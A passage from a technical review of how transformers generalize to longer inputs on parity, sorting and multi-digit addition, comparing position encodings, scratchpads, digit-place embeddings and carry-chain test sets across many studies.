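They discovered this by testing on strings of the trained length, 40 bits, so that every position was a trained one, and varying the probability of a 1 between 0.05 and 0.95. Accuracy fell as the probability moved away from the 0.5 used in training. When they grouped the strings by their number of ones, accuracy was lower for counts that were rare in training, especially low ones. Their explanation is that the model outputs a state after every bit, so low counts in training occur mostly near the start of a string, whereas in the test they also occurred at the end. Random shifts improved accuracy on low counts considerably, presumably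 because they weakened this link between count and position.

Part of the gain from shifting may thus come from better counting. The failure that remained after they removed the encoding doesn't reflect only the missing rule either, since a decoder-only model can still work out positions without an encoding.

Rare counts alone would make accuracy decline gradually. About one in 900 random strings of 40 bits has 30 or more ones. The share rises to 6% at length 48, 73% at length 64 and 99% at length 80. A model that failed only on these counts would lose accuracy over about 40 lengths past L, even though it lacked a general rule. If a model without a general rule uses a method that depends on the exact length, as the parity models of Zhou and colleagues apparently did, its accuracy can collapse suddenly instead.

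Liu and colleagues also tried a scratchpad, in which the correct state follows each bit. It made no difference to accuracy on longer strings until they added a penalty on attention to distant tokens, like the one in ALiBi. With both changes, accuracy was perfect up to length 128. They explain that a model with only the scratchpad can still compute the same shortcut as before, without using the written states. The penalty pushes it to use the latest state and the current bit. The markers used by Zhou and colleagues may have had a similar effect.

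### Randomised positions on fifteen tasks

Ruoss and colleagues applied one remedy to 15 tasks, so their results can be used to compare failures that involve positions with failures that don't. For each training batch, they drew a length n of at most 40, picked n different numbers between 1 and 2,048 at random, and assigned them to the tokens in ascending order. A string of four tokens might have the positions 12, 310, 311 and 1,905. They assigned positions the same way in the tests. Over many batches, the model is trained on the whole range of position values. It can still tell which token comes first, but it can no longer rely on exact distances.

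The table shows the best run's average accuracy (in percent) over the unseen lengths, 41 to 500, for nine of the tasks. The last two columns show the best of five encodings.

| Task | Guessing | No encoding | Ordinary positions | Randomised positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even pairs | 50 | 50.4 | 96.4 | 100.0 |
| Missing duplicate | 50 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 100.0 |
| Bucket sort | 20 | 23.7 | 91.9 | 100.0 |
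| Reverse string | 50 | 52.8 | 62.3 | 95.1 |
| Stack manipulation | 50 | 50.3 | 57.5 | 77.9 |
| Cycle navigation | 20 | 61.9 | 37.6 | 73.6 |
| Binary addition | 50 | 50.1 | 54.3 | 64.5 |
| Binary multiplication | 50 | 49.9 | 52.2 | 52.1 |
| Parity | 50 | 51.9 | 51.8 | 52.6 |

The most informative comparison is between even pairs and parity. In even pairs, the model must decide whether the number of changes between neighbouring bits is even. This number is even exactly when the first and last bits are equal, so although the task sounds like parity, the model only needs to look up two bits. With rotary encoding, randomised positions raised accuracy on even pairs from 51.0% to 100%. Parity has no such simplification, and no encoding raised accuracy on it above 52.6%.

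Accuracy on parity might have improved slightly just past L, since a model that was perfect up to length 64 and guessed at longer lengths would also average 52.6%. But randomised positions did not produce a rule that works up to length 500.

The scores between these extremes are harder to interpret. Binary addition improved by about ten points, and duplicating a string reached about 75%. The remaining errors could occur because the model hasn't learned the rule, but the remedy could also cause them, because a model cannot use a fixed distance to find its target if the distances change from batch to batch.

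For tasks with several output tokens, the column without encodings cannot serve as a second test of the same question, because the models must put the same token in every output slot. They have no restriction on attention to later tokens, and they write their answer into a row of identical empty slots, which they cannot distinguish without positions. They score highest by repeating the most common symbol in the input. For random bits, this would give an average of 52.8% over lengths 41 to 500, which is exactly the score for both reversing and duplicating a string. For five equally likely symbols, it would give 23.6%, and the measured score on bucket sort is 23.7%. Low scores in these rows are therefore no evidence that the model lacked a sorting or reversing procedure.

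Parity has one output token and doesn't depend on order, so that row is a fair test, and the model still failed. Cycle navigation doesn't depend on order either. The model receives a series of steps around a ring of five places, each forwards, backwards or standing still, and must give the final place. The model scored 61.9% without an encoding, far more than with ordinary positions, so encodings evidently hurt on this task. It may have done so much better than on parity because forward and backward steps largely cancel. If the three steps are equally likely, the typical net movement is about 5 places after 40 steps and only 18 after 500, while the number of ones in a random string grows from about 20 to about 250 over the same lengths.

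### Two sorting algorithms without position encodings

Decoder-only models that write their answer token by token are a better test of removing positions, because they have no identical slots to fill. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer models of this kind, with one attention head per layer, to sort 16 different integers. They left out position encodings, citing Kazemnejad and colleagues (2023), and argued that absolute positions would make generalization to longer lists impossible. That claim is too strong, since Zhou and colleagues obtained their sorting results with learned absolute vectors. Leaving out the encodings does make the models easier to analyse.

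The model reads a list of numbers and writes them in ascending order. At each step it must find the smallest input number larger than the one it has just written. It locates this number by value, so a longer list introduces no new position or distance. Gatmiry and colleagues compared models trained on the same data from different starting weights, and all of them sorted 16 numbers perfectly.

Gatmiry and colleagues then disabled the second attention layer. Some models still sorted every list correctly, while the accuracy of the others dropped to around zero. Almost no models fell in between. They call the first type single-stage and the second two-stage.

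In a single-stage model, the only active attention head gives most of its weight to the next number and some to slightly larger ones. The researchers suggest that the rest of the network then picks the right number from these candidates. About 3.6 tokens received a weight above 0.04 at the training length, and this rose to 8.7 with eight times as many numbers.

In a two-stage model, the first attention layer handles most cases in which the next number is close to the current one, and the second handles larger gaps. At typical gaps, the first layer's attention peaked on the right token about 86% of the time and the second layer's about 99.5%. The first layer also seems to give the second an upper limit for its search. When Gatmiry and colleagues forced the first layer to attend to a number they had chosen, the second layer usually attended to a number between the current one and the chosen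 one. At eight times the training length, the first layer in these models still had only 3.1 candidates.

Accordingly, two-stage models stayed almost perfect on lists far longer than 16 elements, while single-stage models failed to generalize. Positional encoding cannot explain the difference, because neither type used it and both had the same training data.

The difference comes from how crowded the numbers are. If K numbers are drawn at random from the integers 1 to N and sorted, the average gap between neighbours is (N + 1)/(K + 1), and the share of gaps equal to 1 is K/N. With N = 256, these values change as follows.

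| Numbers in the list | Average gap | Share of gaps equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% |
| 32 | 7.8 | 13% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% |

About 63% of random 16-number lists contain at least one pair of consecutive integers, so such pairs are common in training. Lists with many numbers close together are rare, and these give a single-stage model too many candidates. Crowding increases steadily with length, with no jump at 17 numbers, so this mechanism should produce a gradual decline.

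Gatmiry and colleagues confirmed the cause without longer lists by giving the models short lists of consecutive integers in random order. Two-stage models could sort these lists, but single-stage models could not. The single-stage models therefore already had the fault at the training length, even though they scored perfectly on random lists of 16.

Which algorithm a model learns depends partly on chance. With N = 128 and the same initial scale for the random weights in both layers, 26 of 100 seeds led to two-stage models. When Gatmiry and colleagues increased the second layer's initial scale from 0.01 to 0.013, all the models were two-stage. When they instead increased the first layer's scale to 0.012, none were. An average over the 100 original seeds would mix two kinds of curve and might not resemble either of them.

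Gatmiry and colleagues also trained models to find the smallest number in a list that could contain duplicates. Again some models used the second attention layer and others did not, but here the single-stage models generalized better. Two-stage models made mistakes when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in long lists. Single-stage models were more accurate on such lists but less accurate on lists with duplicates. In both tasks, accuracy on longer lists depended on whether the inputs a model handled badly became more common with length.

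### Parity in a test of seven theories

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, found that many models don't learn parity even up to L. The argument that one pass has no simple rule for parity suggests instead that a model could learn it up to L and then fail on longer inputs. They compared the predictions of seven theories about what transformers can do with results from small transformers and large language models. The table lists the predictions for parity and for majority (whether most bits are ones), and how often each theory's predictions matched the results on longer inputs.

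| Theory | Model of a transformer | Parity | Majority | Correct on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Attention to one token at a time; no periodic counting | hard | hard | 10 of 16 |
| AC⁰ | Fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates | hard | hard | 8 of 16 |
| TC⁰ | The same circuits with threshold gates added | easy | easy | 8 of 16 |
| C-RASP | Programs that count earlier tokens with some property | hard | easy | 13 of 16 |
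| MPC | Machines that exchange messages in rounds | easy | easy | 8 of 16 |
| BAPO | Limited information flow from earlier to later tokens | easy | hard | 8 of 16 |
| Sensitivity | Effect of single-bit changes on the answer | hard | easy | 5 of 6 |

In the experiments, transformers learned majority and applied it to longer inputs, but they failed on parity. Only C-RASP and the sensitivity theory predicted both results. C-RASP programs can count the ones and compare counts, but they cannot test whether a count is odd. The sensitivity theory is based on how many single-bit flips change a function's output. In a string of n bits, all n flips change the parity, while the average number that change the majority grows only like √n. Hahn and Rofin, who proposed this theory in 2024, showed that for highly sensitive functions, small changes to a network's weights ruin a correct solution, and such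 solutions are hard to find by training.

Altabaa and colleagues consider this the most likely explanation, because their models failed on the training data. On 65,536 training examples of eight-bit strings, accuracy ranged from 49.7% to 59.1% across five seeds. There are only 256 different eight-bit strings, so a small lookup table would have been enough. For longer inputs, they trained on lengths from 8 to 32 and tested up to 256, with three model sizes, nine choices of position encoding (including none) and five seeds per combination. No combination solved parity. If a model guesses at every length, its low score on long strings is not a collapse past L, as with the one-layer copying models.

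This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, whose transformers learned parity on strings of 100 bits, but the training signal was different. They gave the model the correct parity after every bit, so each long string contained many short, easy problems. The models of Altabaa and colleagues had to learn from one answer per string. In another task in the same study, deciding whether a graph contained a given edge, small transformers failed when trained only on the final answer but succeeded with feedback on every edge. Denser feedback probably explains the difference on parity too, although no experiment has isolated its effect.

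The small transformers could learn parity when the answer depended on only two or three fixed positions, and some generalized to longer inputs. Training becomes difficult when the answer depends on every bit in a growing string.

Altabaa and colleagues also tested five large language models on inputs of 8 to 128 items, giving each a task description and three solved examples. With reasoning switched off, the models had to answer without intermediate steps, and none solved parity at length 128. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to that length, and the paper's listed exceptions do not include parity. Reasoning lets a model write down a running result, as the scratchpads did for the small transformers.

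## Addition with digit-place embeddings: whether the drop moves with the trained index range

Unlike parity, addition has digits to line up, so researchers can use it to test directly how much of a failure comes from untrained positions. They give each digit an embedding for its place in the number, choose which places the model sees in training, and check whether accuracy drops where the trained places end. If untrained places cause the failure, training more of them should move the drop, even if the training problems don't get longer.

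### Abacus embeddings

McLeish and colleagues designed Abacus embeddings to help transformers line up digits of the same place value. They write every number with its units digit first, so 653 + 49 = 702 becomes 356 + 94 = 207, and count places from the start of each number. The units digits of both operands and of the answer share one learned vector, the tens digits share another, and so on.

If the count always started at 1 during training, a model trained on numbers of at most 20 digits would have no trained vector for place 21. McLeish and colleagues therefore start the count at a random offset between 1 and a maximum k, using the same offset for every number in a training batch. With an offset of 60, the units digits get vector 60, the tens digits 61 and the hundreds digits 62. If operands have at most L digits, the model trains the vectors for places 1 to k + L − 1 over many batches.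 In tests, the count always starts at 1.

The models trained on 20 million additions with operands of up to 20 digits and k = 100, which covers places up to 119. On longer problems, with operands of up to 100 digits, average exact match was 92.9% for a standard transformer and 99.1% for one that applies the same layers repeatedly and feeds the input back in at each layer. Training had covered all the places both models needed, so untrained places can't explain the errors that the second model avoided.

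### Moving the end of the trained range

The offset test changes k and keeps the training length fixed. The table compares the highest trained place with McLeish and colleagues' results for operands of equal length.

| Training length L | Maximum offset k | Highest trained place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25, 50, 75, 100 | 44, 69, 94, 119 | Models handled longer numbers as k increased |
| 20 | 101 | 120 | At least 95% accuracy up to 120 digits |
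| 30 | 175 | 204 | Longest reported extrapolation, 6.8 times L |
| 40 | 175 | 214 | Models struggled with the highest places |

The first row is the best evidence that the drop moves with the trained range, because all four groups of models trained on numbers of up to 20 digits and differed only in the range of places. In the next two rows, the longest successful additions end exactly at the last trained place, since 6.8 times 30 is 204. McLeish and colleagues assume this limit because the vectors beyond it are untrained.

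The last row shows that the trained range has no sharp edge. A model sees place 214 only when the offset is 175 and a number has the full 40 digits. If all offsets and operand lengths are equally likely, the share of training operands that use the place s steps from the top of the range (with s = 1 for the top place itself) is

s(s + 1) / (2kL), for s up to L.

For the models in the last row, only one operand in 7,000 trains place 214, while about 12% train each place from 40 to 175. A place in the middle of the range therefore gets 820 times as much training as the top one. McLeish and colleagues also blame infrequent updates and expect longer training to help. Accuracy can thus start to decline before the trained range ends, so even a failure caused only by the indices may not appear as a sudden collapse.

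Place embeddings also help only with the positions they encode. Abacus embeddings encode a digit's place in its number, but not the number's place in a list. In another experiment, McLeish and colleagues trained models to sort lists of up to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each. When they raised the maximum number of digits to 30, Abacus embeddings scored 68.6%, compared with 55.3% for FIRE. When they instead raised the maximum list length to 30, Abacus embeddings scored only 9.7%, compared with 21.4% for FIRE.

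### Position coupling

Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, independently developed almost the same method. They also give digits of equal significance the same position number and start from a random number in training. However, they reverse only the answer and pad numbers with zeros to a common length. For 653 + 49 = 702, the model reads 653 + 049 and writes 2070. If the count starts at 6, each operand gets positions 6, 7 and 8 from left to right, and the answer gets 8, 7, 6 and 5, so the units digits 3, 9 and 2 all have position 8.

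In their main experiment, they trained one-layer models with four attention heads and set the range of positions to allow tests of up to 200 digits. They counted a length as solved if the median exact match over eight runs was above 95%.

| Training length L | Longest solved length | Ratio to L |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 7.0 |
| 20 | 135 | 6.75 |
| 30 | 200 (test limit) | at least 6.7 |
| 40 | 200 (test limit) | at least 5 |

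The first two rows contradict a simple version of the index account, because both groups of models had trained positions for 200 digits yet became unreliable after 70 and 135. The trained range sets an upper limit on length, but here the point where the models became unreliable changed with the training length. The ratio in the table doesn't hold generally. When Cho and colleagues tested up to 500 digits, training on up to 80 digits was not enough, while training on up to 160 gave strong results.

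One likely reason is that a model trained on 10 digits has to distinguish a place only from its nearest neighbours. In a 100-digit number, it must also ignore digits up to 99 places away, and training doesn't directly constrain how much attention those digits receive. Shorter training numbers also give each position fewer updates. Both explanations could apply even when every position appears in training.

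Cho and colleagues also tested whether training every position is enough when matching digits are not aligned. They numbered all the tokens in a problem consecutively from a random start, so every position was trained but matching digits no longer shared a number. These models generalized poorly, as did models without any encoding. In copying, models with coupled positions trained on up to 40 digits copied strings of up to 300 almost perfectly, while models with consecutive numbering or no encoding failed as soon as the strings exceeded the training length.

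McLeish and colleagues changed the range of places but kept the digits aligned. This comparison removed the alignment and kept random starts. Addition improved most when models had both alignment and random starts. Marker tokens beside the digits (index hints) also provide alignment, but in Cho and colleagues' tests they worked only up to about 50 digits.

Nevermann and Gros (2026) give further evidence in *Distance generalization in transformers* that familiar positions are not enough. They kept every sequence at 256 tokens and changed only how far back a model had to read. They trained models to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens, then tested them at other delays. They scored each token as if all earlier tokens were right, so errors could not accumulate. Accuracy was high at the trained delays with every encoding but declined outside them, most with rotary encoding. Models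 without an encoding did best.

Nevermann and Gros also varied the end of the trained range, training models on delays from 0 up to 5, 10, 20, 30 or 50. Models trained on wider ranges handled longer delays, but the gain grew more slowly than the range. This is a version of the offset test for distance, and again the drop moved but had no fixed relation to the end of the range.

### What the coupled models learned

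Cho and colleagues also examined attention in a one-layer model with two heads. One head attended to the two operand digits in the current column. The other determined whether to add a carry by attending to the previous column's two operand digits and the answer digit the model had just written there.

In 653 + 49, for example, the tens digits 5 and 4 add up to 9, so whether there is a carry into the hundreds depends on whether the units column produced one. The model has already written 0 as the tens digit of the answer. A column sum of 9 can only give a 0 if a carry came in, so a carry must also go out. This rule uses the same few digits however far the carry has travelled.

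Cho and colleagues also proved that, for token vectors of dimension d ≥ 21, there is a one-layer, two-head transformer of this kind that adds numbers of up to 2^⌊(d−17)/2⌋ − 2 digits. For d = 37, this is 1,022 digits. The attention patterns suggest that training can find something close to the solution in the proof, though it doesn't always succeed. Six-layer models were slightly less reliable than shallower ones, which they attribute to shortcuts that fit only the trained lengths.

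### More numbers to add

Adding more than two numbers changes the procedure, because each new number gives the model another digit to read in every column. In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2025) trained models on sums of 2 to 10 numbers with 1 to 10 digits each and tested them on up to 30 numbers of 30 digits. Without intermediate steps, exact match was close to zero outside the trained range, even with coupled positions.

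They then had the model write running totals in a scratchpad. For 57 + 48 + 96, it writes 000, 750, 501 and 102, which are the totals 0, 57, 105 and 201 with their digits reversed. The model now adds two numbers at a time, so the number of tokens it must read at each step stays constant. It must also find the next number to add, so the researchers gave every token a second position number, which links each operand to the matching running total.

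With both changes, the main six-layer model had a median exact match of at least 67.8% at every combination of count and length up to 30 numbers of 30 digits. A two-layer model with two heads per layer reached at least 90%. The largest problems require 1,023 output tokens, so 90% means an average error rate of about one in 10,000 tokens. With the same scratchpad, models that used FIRE or no positional encoding failed completely on 13 numbers of 13 digits.

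The attention patterns in the trained models fit this explanation. When a model without a scratchpad added 11 numbers, its attention formed 11 separate lines, one for each digit it had to find. With a scratchpad and coupled positions, each head mostly attended to one digit from the problem and one from the previous total.

A smaller experiment in the same paper separates two changes that the parity experiment with index hints had combined. When models with FIRE or no positional encoding wrote the running parity after each bit, without help in matching positions, their accurate answers extended to 35 bits. When the models also had coupled positions, they were nearly perfect up to 100 bits.

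### What remains hard once the digits line up

In *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2024) trained models on numbers of at most five digits and tested them on numbers of up to 50 digits. The models read the whole problem and output all the digits of the answer at once. The researchers padded both numbers on the left to a fixed width, so matching digits were always the same distance apart. Accuracy dropped sharply at six digits with absolute positions, but stayed high on much longer numbers with relative positions.

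Accuracy in the second curve declined gradually and then fell abruptly at 50 digits, so the curve had both of the shapes that researchers use to diagnose failures. Sabbaghi and colleagues attribute the abrupt fall to the padding. In training, padding always separated the plus sign from the second number, but 50-digit numbers left no room for it. If they are right, a sudden collapse can occur 45 digits past the training length even when every distance between tokens was trained. Testing the same numbers in a wider layout would check this explanation.

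They attribute the gradual decline to cascading carries. When two digits add up to 9, the column passes on a carry only if it receives one, so several such columns in a row make the answer depend on digits much further to the right. Accuracy fell significantly as these cascades became longer. Long runs of ordinary carries were not especially hard, because a column whose digits add up to 10 or more produces a carry whether or not it receives one.

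Sabbaghi and colleagues also write that long cascades are too rare to affect average accuracy noticeably, which seems to conflict with this explanation, but both could be true. About 1.4% of random five-digit additions contain a carry that passes through at least two columns with a sum of 9, compared with about 20% of 50-digit additions. Only about one 50-digit addition in 5,000 contains a carry that passes through five or more such columns, which is impossible in a five-digit problem. Cascades that are possible but rare in training could therefore lower the average, even though entirely new ones are too rare to change it much.

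They tested the role of cascades by changing the training data. In one training set, they drew half the examples at random and half evenly across cascade lengths, still using at most five digits. On 40-digit sums, this mixture gave better results at most cascade lengths than either kind of sampling alone. The improvement can't come from new positions, because the layout and the encoding stayed the same.

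The difficulty probably also depends on how the model writes its answer. The coupled models of Cho and colleagues write the units digit first and can infer a carry from the last digit they wrote. The models of Sabbaghi and colleagues output every digit at once, so they must trace the cascade through the operands.

Sabbaghi and colleagues also tried to teach alignment through data. They added zeros to the right of both numbers, turning 12 + 34 into 1200 + 3400, and trained a model with absolute positions on these shifted problems. It solved new shifted problems more than 99.9% of the time but still failed on longer numbers. On 10-digit sums, most errors were in the units digit, although the model could add single digits. In training, the low places had always contained zeros when the high places contained nonzero digits, and the model had learned this accidental pattern.

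### Whether the unrepaired model could already add

In both studies, accuracy on longer problems recovered when the researchers repaired the index, which shows that the original failure depended on the index. But the repair was present throughout training and may have changed what the model learned, so the recovery doesn't show that an ordinary model had already learned to add and was only attending to the wrong positions.

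A one-layer model without position encoding gives the same first answer token however the prompt tokens are ordered, as long as the last one stays in place. Cho and colleagues calculated that such a model can solve at most 0.13% of five-digit additions. With coupled positions, a one-layer model can add 200-digit numbers, so the model without an encoding can't have contained the same procedure.

Position encodings can also affect which rule a larger model learns. *Number Cookbook* (2024) compared models with 100 million parameters, trained on numbers of up to eight digits and tested on up to 20. Rotary encoding led the models to learn a shortcut tied to the number's length, while ALiBi and no position encoding made this less likely. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026), a simplified version of shared positions failed in a very small model, so shared positions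 don't guarantee that a model learns a general rule.

The offset test is less vulnerable to this objection. Models with k = 25 and k = 100 have the same alignment and train on numbers of the same length, so they probably learn similar rules for a column. But the offset itself influences which rules a model learns. Without it, the first place always contains the units digit, and a model could learn a separate rule for each place. Random offsets make the same vector stand for units in one batch and thousands in another, which favours a single rule for all columns.

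Repairing the index after training would be a better test of what the model had already learned, but the known attempts are inconclusive. For example, stretching the trained position table didn't help Singh and colleagues' single attention head, even though the head already had the right rule within the trained range. A failed repair therefore doesn't prove that the rule is missing.

*Number Cookbook* reports attempts to give the language model Llama-3.1-8B a different position encoding, tokenizer or number format through further training. These changes disrupted the model's existing behaviour and made it substantially worse, so the results can't show whether it had a general rule for addition either.

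One attempt did succeed, in multiplication by a single digit. Cho and colleagues report that Duan and Shi achieved perfect accuracy on numbers ten times longer than those in training (*From Interpolation to Extrapolation*, 2023). Duan and Shi used hand-designed corrections to the attention scores, but they also retrained the model, which may have changed its rule as well.

Abacus embeddings would allow a cleaner experiment. A model trained on 20-digit numbers with a k of 25 has no trained vectors beyond place 44, or 45 counting the answer's extra digit. An experimenter could freeze the rest of the network and train only the missing vectors, using short additions with larger offsets. If the model could then add 100-digit numbers, it must have learned the rule for adding a column during its original training.

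## Addition with short and long carries: how the choice of test problems sets the curve

Most tests of addition use random numbers. In a random sum, a carry seldom travels far, so a model that can't handle long carries may still score well. It can score zero if every test problem contains a long carry. The same model's measured accuracy may therefore decline gradually or collapse suddenly, depending on the test problems.

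### Carries and the order of the digits

Long addition works from right to left. In 381 + 619, the units add up to 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. The tens add up to 9, which the carry raises to 10, so we write 0 and carry 1 again. The same happens in the hundreds, and the answer is 1000. Lowering the last digit of the problem by one gives 381 + 618, where no column produces a carry. The answer is then 999, which differs from 1000 in every digit.

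A column of two random digits creates a carry (a sum of 10 or more) with probability 0.45, stops any incoming carry (a sum of 8 or less) with probability 0.45, and passes one on (a sum of exactly 9) with probability 0.1. A carry chain is a run of adjacent columns through which one carry must pass, so a long chain needs many consecutive columns that sum to 9.

In forward order, the model writes the highest digit first, as people normally write numbers. That digit can depend on a carry from the lower columns, so the model has to check the columns to the right until it reaches one that doesn't add up to 9, all before it has written any of the lower digits. In a long random sum, checking the next column is enough 90% of the time, and checking the next two is enough 99% of the time. In 381 + 619, the first two columns both add up to 9, so the carry depends on the last column.

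When the model writes the sum in reverse, it starts with the units digit. Each step then needs only the two digits in the current column and the carry from the previous column, however long the carry chain is. The model can infer that carry as the coupled models of Cho and colleagues did.

Forward order also has a method that works at every length, which Zhou, Bradley and colleagues wrote as a RASP-L program. It numbers the columns whose digits don't add up to 9, from left to right. If numbered column k creates a carry, the carry passes through any 9s to its left and ends in column k − 1. For 0381 + 0619, the column sums are 0, 9, 9 and 10. Only the first and last columns get numbers, 1 and 2, so the carry from column 2 ends in column 1 and the answer starts with 1.

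The program has no loops, so a transformer can run it in one pass. Forward addition therefore doesn't have the same obstacle as parity, but its program is much longer than the one for reversed order. Zhou and colleagues suggest that transformers tend to learn the shortest program that fits their training data. For random sums, a program that looks only a few columns ahead would fit almost perfectly.

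In either order, the model must also find the matching digits. Zhou and colleagues made this easier with index hints, as they did for parity. The problem 54 + 37 becomes a5b4 + a3b7, with the answer a9b1 in forward order and b1a9 in reversed order. After writing the marker b, the model can look for the two earlier b's and read the digits after them, 4 and 7.

### Random sums and longest-chain sums at 50 digits

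Zhou and colleagues trained 20 models for each training length and digit order, using index hints and the packed and shifted texts that train every position. They tested the models on two sets of 50-digit sums, one with random sums and one with sums that have the longest possible carry chain, as in 381 + 619.

Models using either digit order generalized well to 50 digits on random sums. On sums with the longest carry chains, most reversed-order runs were perfect once the training length exceeded 40, but forward-order models failed entirely at every training length.

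The forward models' success on random sums is weak evidence that they had learned to add. A rule that looks only four columns ahead, and assumes that no carry arrives if the digits in each of those columns add up to 9, gets about 0.2% of random 50-digit sums wrong. By the study's default settings, each test set contained 320 problems, so we would expect the rule to get fewer than one wrong on average.

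Their failure on longest-chain sums doesn't show that accuracy collapsed past the training length either. The longest chain in a 50-digit sum passes through 49 columns that each add up to 9, whereas 100 million random columns contain only about one run of eight or more such columns. A forward model trained on sums of up to 45 digits had seen numbers almost as long as the test numbers, but no chains of comparable length. It would probably also have failed on longest-chain sums of 20 digits, well within its trained range. Zhou and colleagues tested only at 50 digits, so their results can't confirm this.

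Reversed-order models also learned faster in their experiments, with training sums of up to 45 digits. But in *Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026), forward-order models learned faster overall when trained to add four numbers of at most three digits each. Models trained in either order learned the highest digit of the answer first. Zhao and colleagues explain that this is the only answer digit that a single input digit helps to predict before the model has some estimate of the carries. Three-digit numbers are also too short for long carry chains, so forward order has little disadvantage there.

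### An illustration: two curves from one model

Suppose a model fails exactly when a carry must pass through two or more columns that add up to 9. A forward-order model would do this if it determined each incoming carry from only the next two columns and defaulted to no carry when both add up to 9.

A random column creates a carry with probability 0.45, and each of the next two columns passes it on with probability 0.1. Each column therefore starts a fatal chain with probability 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0045. An n-digit sum has n − 2 columns in which such a chain can start, so accuracy is approximately

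A(n) ≈ (1 − 0.0045)ⁿ⁻².

This gives about 0.84 at 40 digits and 0.64 at 100. For the exact value, we can add one column at a time:

A(n) = A(n − 1) − 0.0045 A(n − 3).

The subtracted term is the probability that the last three columns form a fatal chain and the columns before them contain none. The table gives exact results for this model and for two variants, one that fails after a single column whose digits add up to 9 and one that fails after three such columns.

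| Digits in random sums | Fails after one 9 | Fails after two 9s | Fails after three 9s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 40 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 200 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.92 |

All three models lack a procedure for long carries, but one curve falls steeply and another is almost flat. None of the curves changes at the training length. On longest-chain sums, all three models score zero at every length in the table. The model that fails after two 9s already gets every such three-digit problem wrong, including 381 + 619.

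On random sums, this model has nearly the same accuracy curve, even on a logarithmic scale, as a model that has the full procedure but makes random errors on one column in 220. On longest-chain sums of 40 digits, however, the model with random errors would still score about 0.83.

A missing procedure can also produce a sudden drop exactly at the training length L. Suppose a model has learned to handle every chain that fits into L columns, but no longer ones. Its accuracy on longest-chain sums would fall from 1 to 0 just past L, while its accuracy on random sums would barely change. *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024) puts the probability of such a failure on random digits below 1/10ᴸ⁻¹, which is one in a billion when L is 10.

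Some language models seem to follow a rule like the one in the table's second column. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that they usually add three-digit numbers correctly when the next column determines the carry, but often fail when they must look further.

A model that lacks a general procedure for addition can therefore show either a sudden collapse or a gradual decline. To separate the effects of length and carries, an experimenter can plot accuracy against the number of digits while keeping the length of the carry chain fixed. For the hypothetical model, each chain length would give a flat line, at 1 if the carry passes through at most one 9 and at 0 if it passes through more. Varying the chain length at a fixed number of digits would then show where the model's procedure stops working.

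### Training on balanced chain lengths

If forward-order models fail because random sums contain too few long chains to learn from, training on sums with more of them should help. Zhou and colleagues tested this with balanced carry sampling, which picks a chain length uniformly between zero and the length of the number, places the chain at random, and fills in digits to produce it. About half of the training sums therefore had a chain covering at least half of the number. In random 40-digit sums, a chain through 19 or more columns that add up to 9 occurs about once in 10¹⁸ problems.

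With this training, both forward-order and reversed-order models generalized well to 50-digit sums with the longest carry chains. The index hints and position encoding were unchanged, so the earlier failure can't have come from untrained positions or an inability to find the matching digits. Sabbaghi and colleagues' mixture of random sums and long carry cascades had a similar effect in models that output all digits at once.

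It is less certain that the forward-order models had learned the general method. Balanced sampling creates long runs of columns that add up to 9 only where a carry passes through them, so long runs without a carry remain as rare as in random sums. A model could therefore learn that a long run of 9s always receives a carry, without checking where the run ends. It would correctly answer 1000 for 381 + 619, but would also answer 1000 for 381 + 618, which is 999. A control set of long runs without a carry would reveal this error. Neither of the two test sets would, because the longest-chain sums always contain a carry and the random sums contain almost no long runs.

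### Varying the chain at a fixed number of digits

Two recent studies kept the number of digits fixed and varied the length of the carry chain. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) trained models on correct sums of up to 10 digits. The models then answered slightly longer sums and were trained on their own answers, with one digit added per round until the sums had 19 digits. They used neither index hints nor a position encoding.

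Lee and colleagues tested these models on 20-digit sums, with at least 500 problems for each length of the longest carry chain. Reversed-order models stayed almost perfect at every chain length. Forward-order accuracy fell to 80% when the carry crossed all 20 columns. Forward order therefore doesn't always fail completely on sums with the longest chains, even without balanced sampling. The two studies differ in encoding, hints, training method and test length, so it isn't clear which of these explains the better result.

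Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, used masked diffusion models, which are transformers that start with a blank answer and can fill in its digits in any order. These models usually start with the digit they are most confident about. Kim and No used the same trained weights to compare this order with filling in the digits from right to left. In the experiments described above, the researchers trained separate models for the two orders, so the models may have learned different rules.

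They trained small two-layer models on 20,000 random sums, writing every number with 32 digits in both training and tests. They defined a chain's length as the number of consecutive columns that add up to 9, whether or not a carry enters the chain. Based on the probabilities given earlier, the longest chain in 20,000 such sums is probably only five or six columns.

With standard training, the models solved every tested chain when they filled in the units first, including chains of 28 or more columns. Kim and No tried two other training methods that favour confident predictions. PUMA trains on partly filled answers where the positions the model is most confident about are filled in first. PAPL gives more weight to digits the model already predicts well. The table shows exact match for both methods.

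| Minimum chain length | PUMA, most confident first | PUMA, units first | PAPL, most confident first | PAPL, units first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random sums) | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 4 | 0.868 | 1.000 | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| 12 | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.618 | 0.724 |
| 20 | 0.826 | 1.000 | 0.462 | 0.580 |
| 24 | 0.868 | 1.000 | 0.254 | 0.308 |
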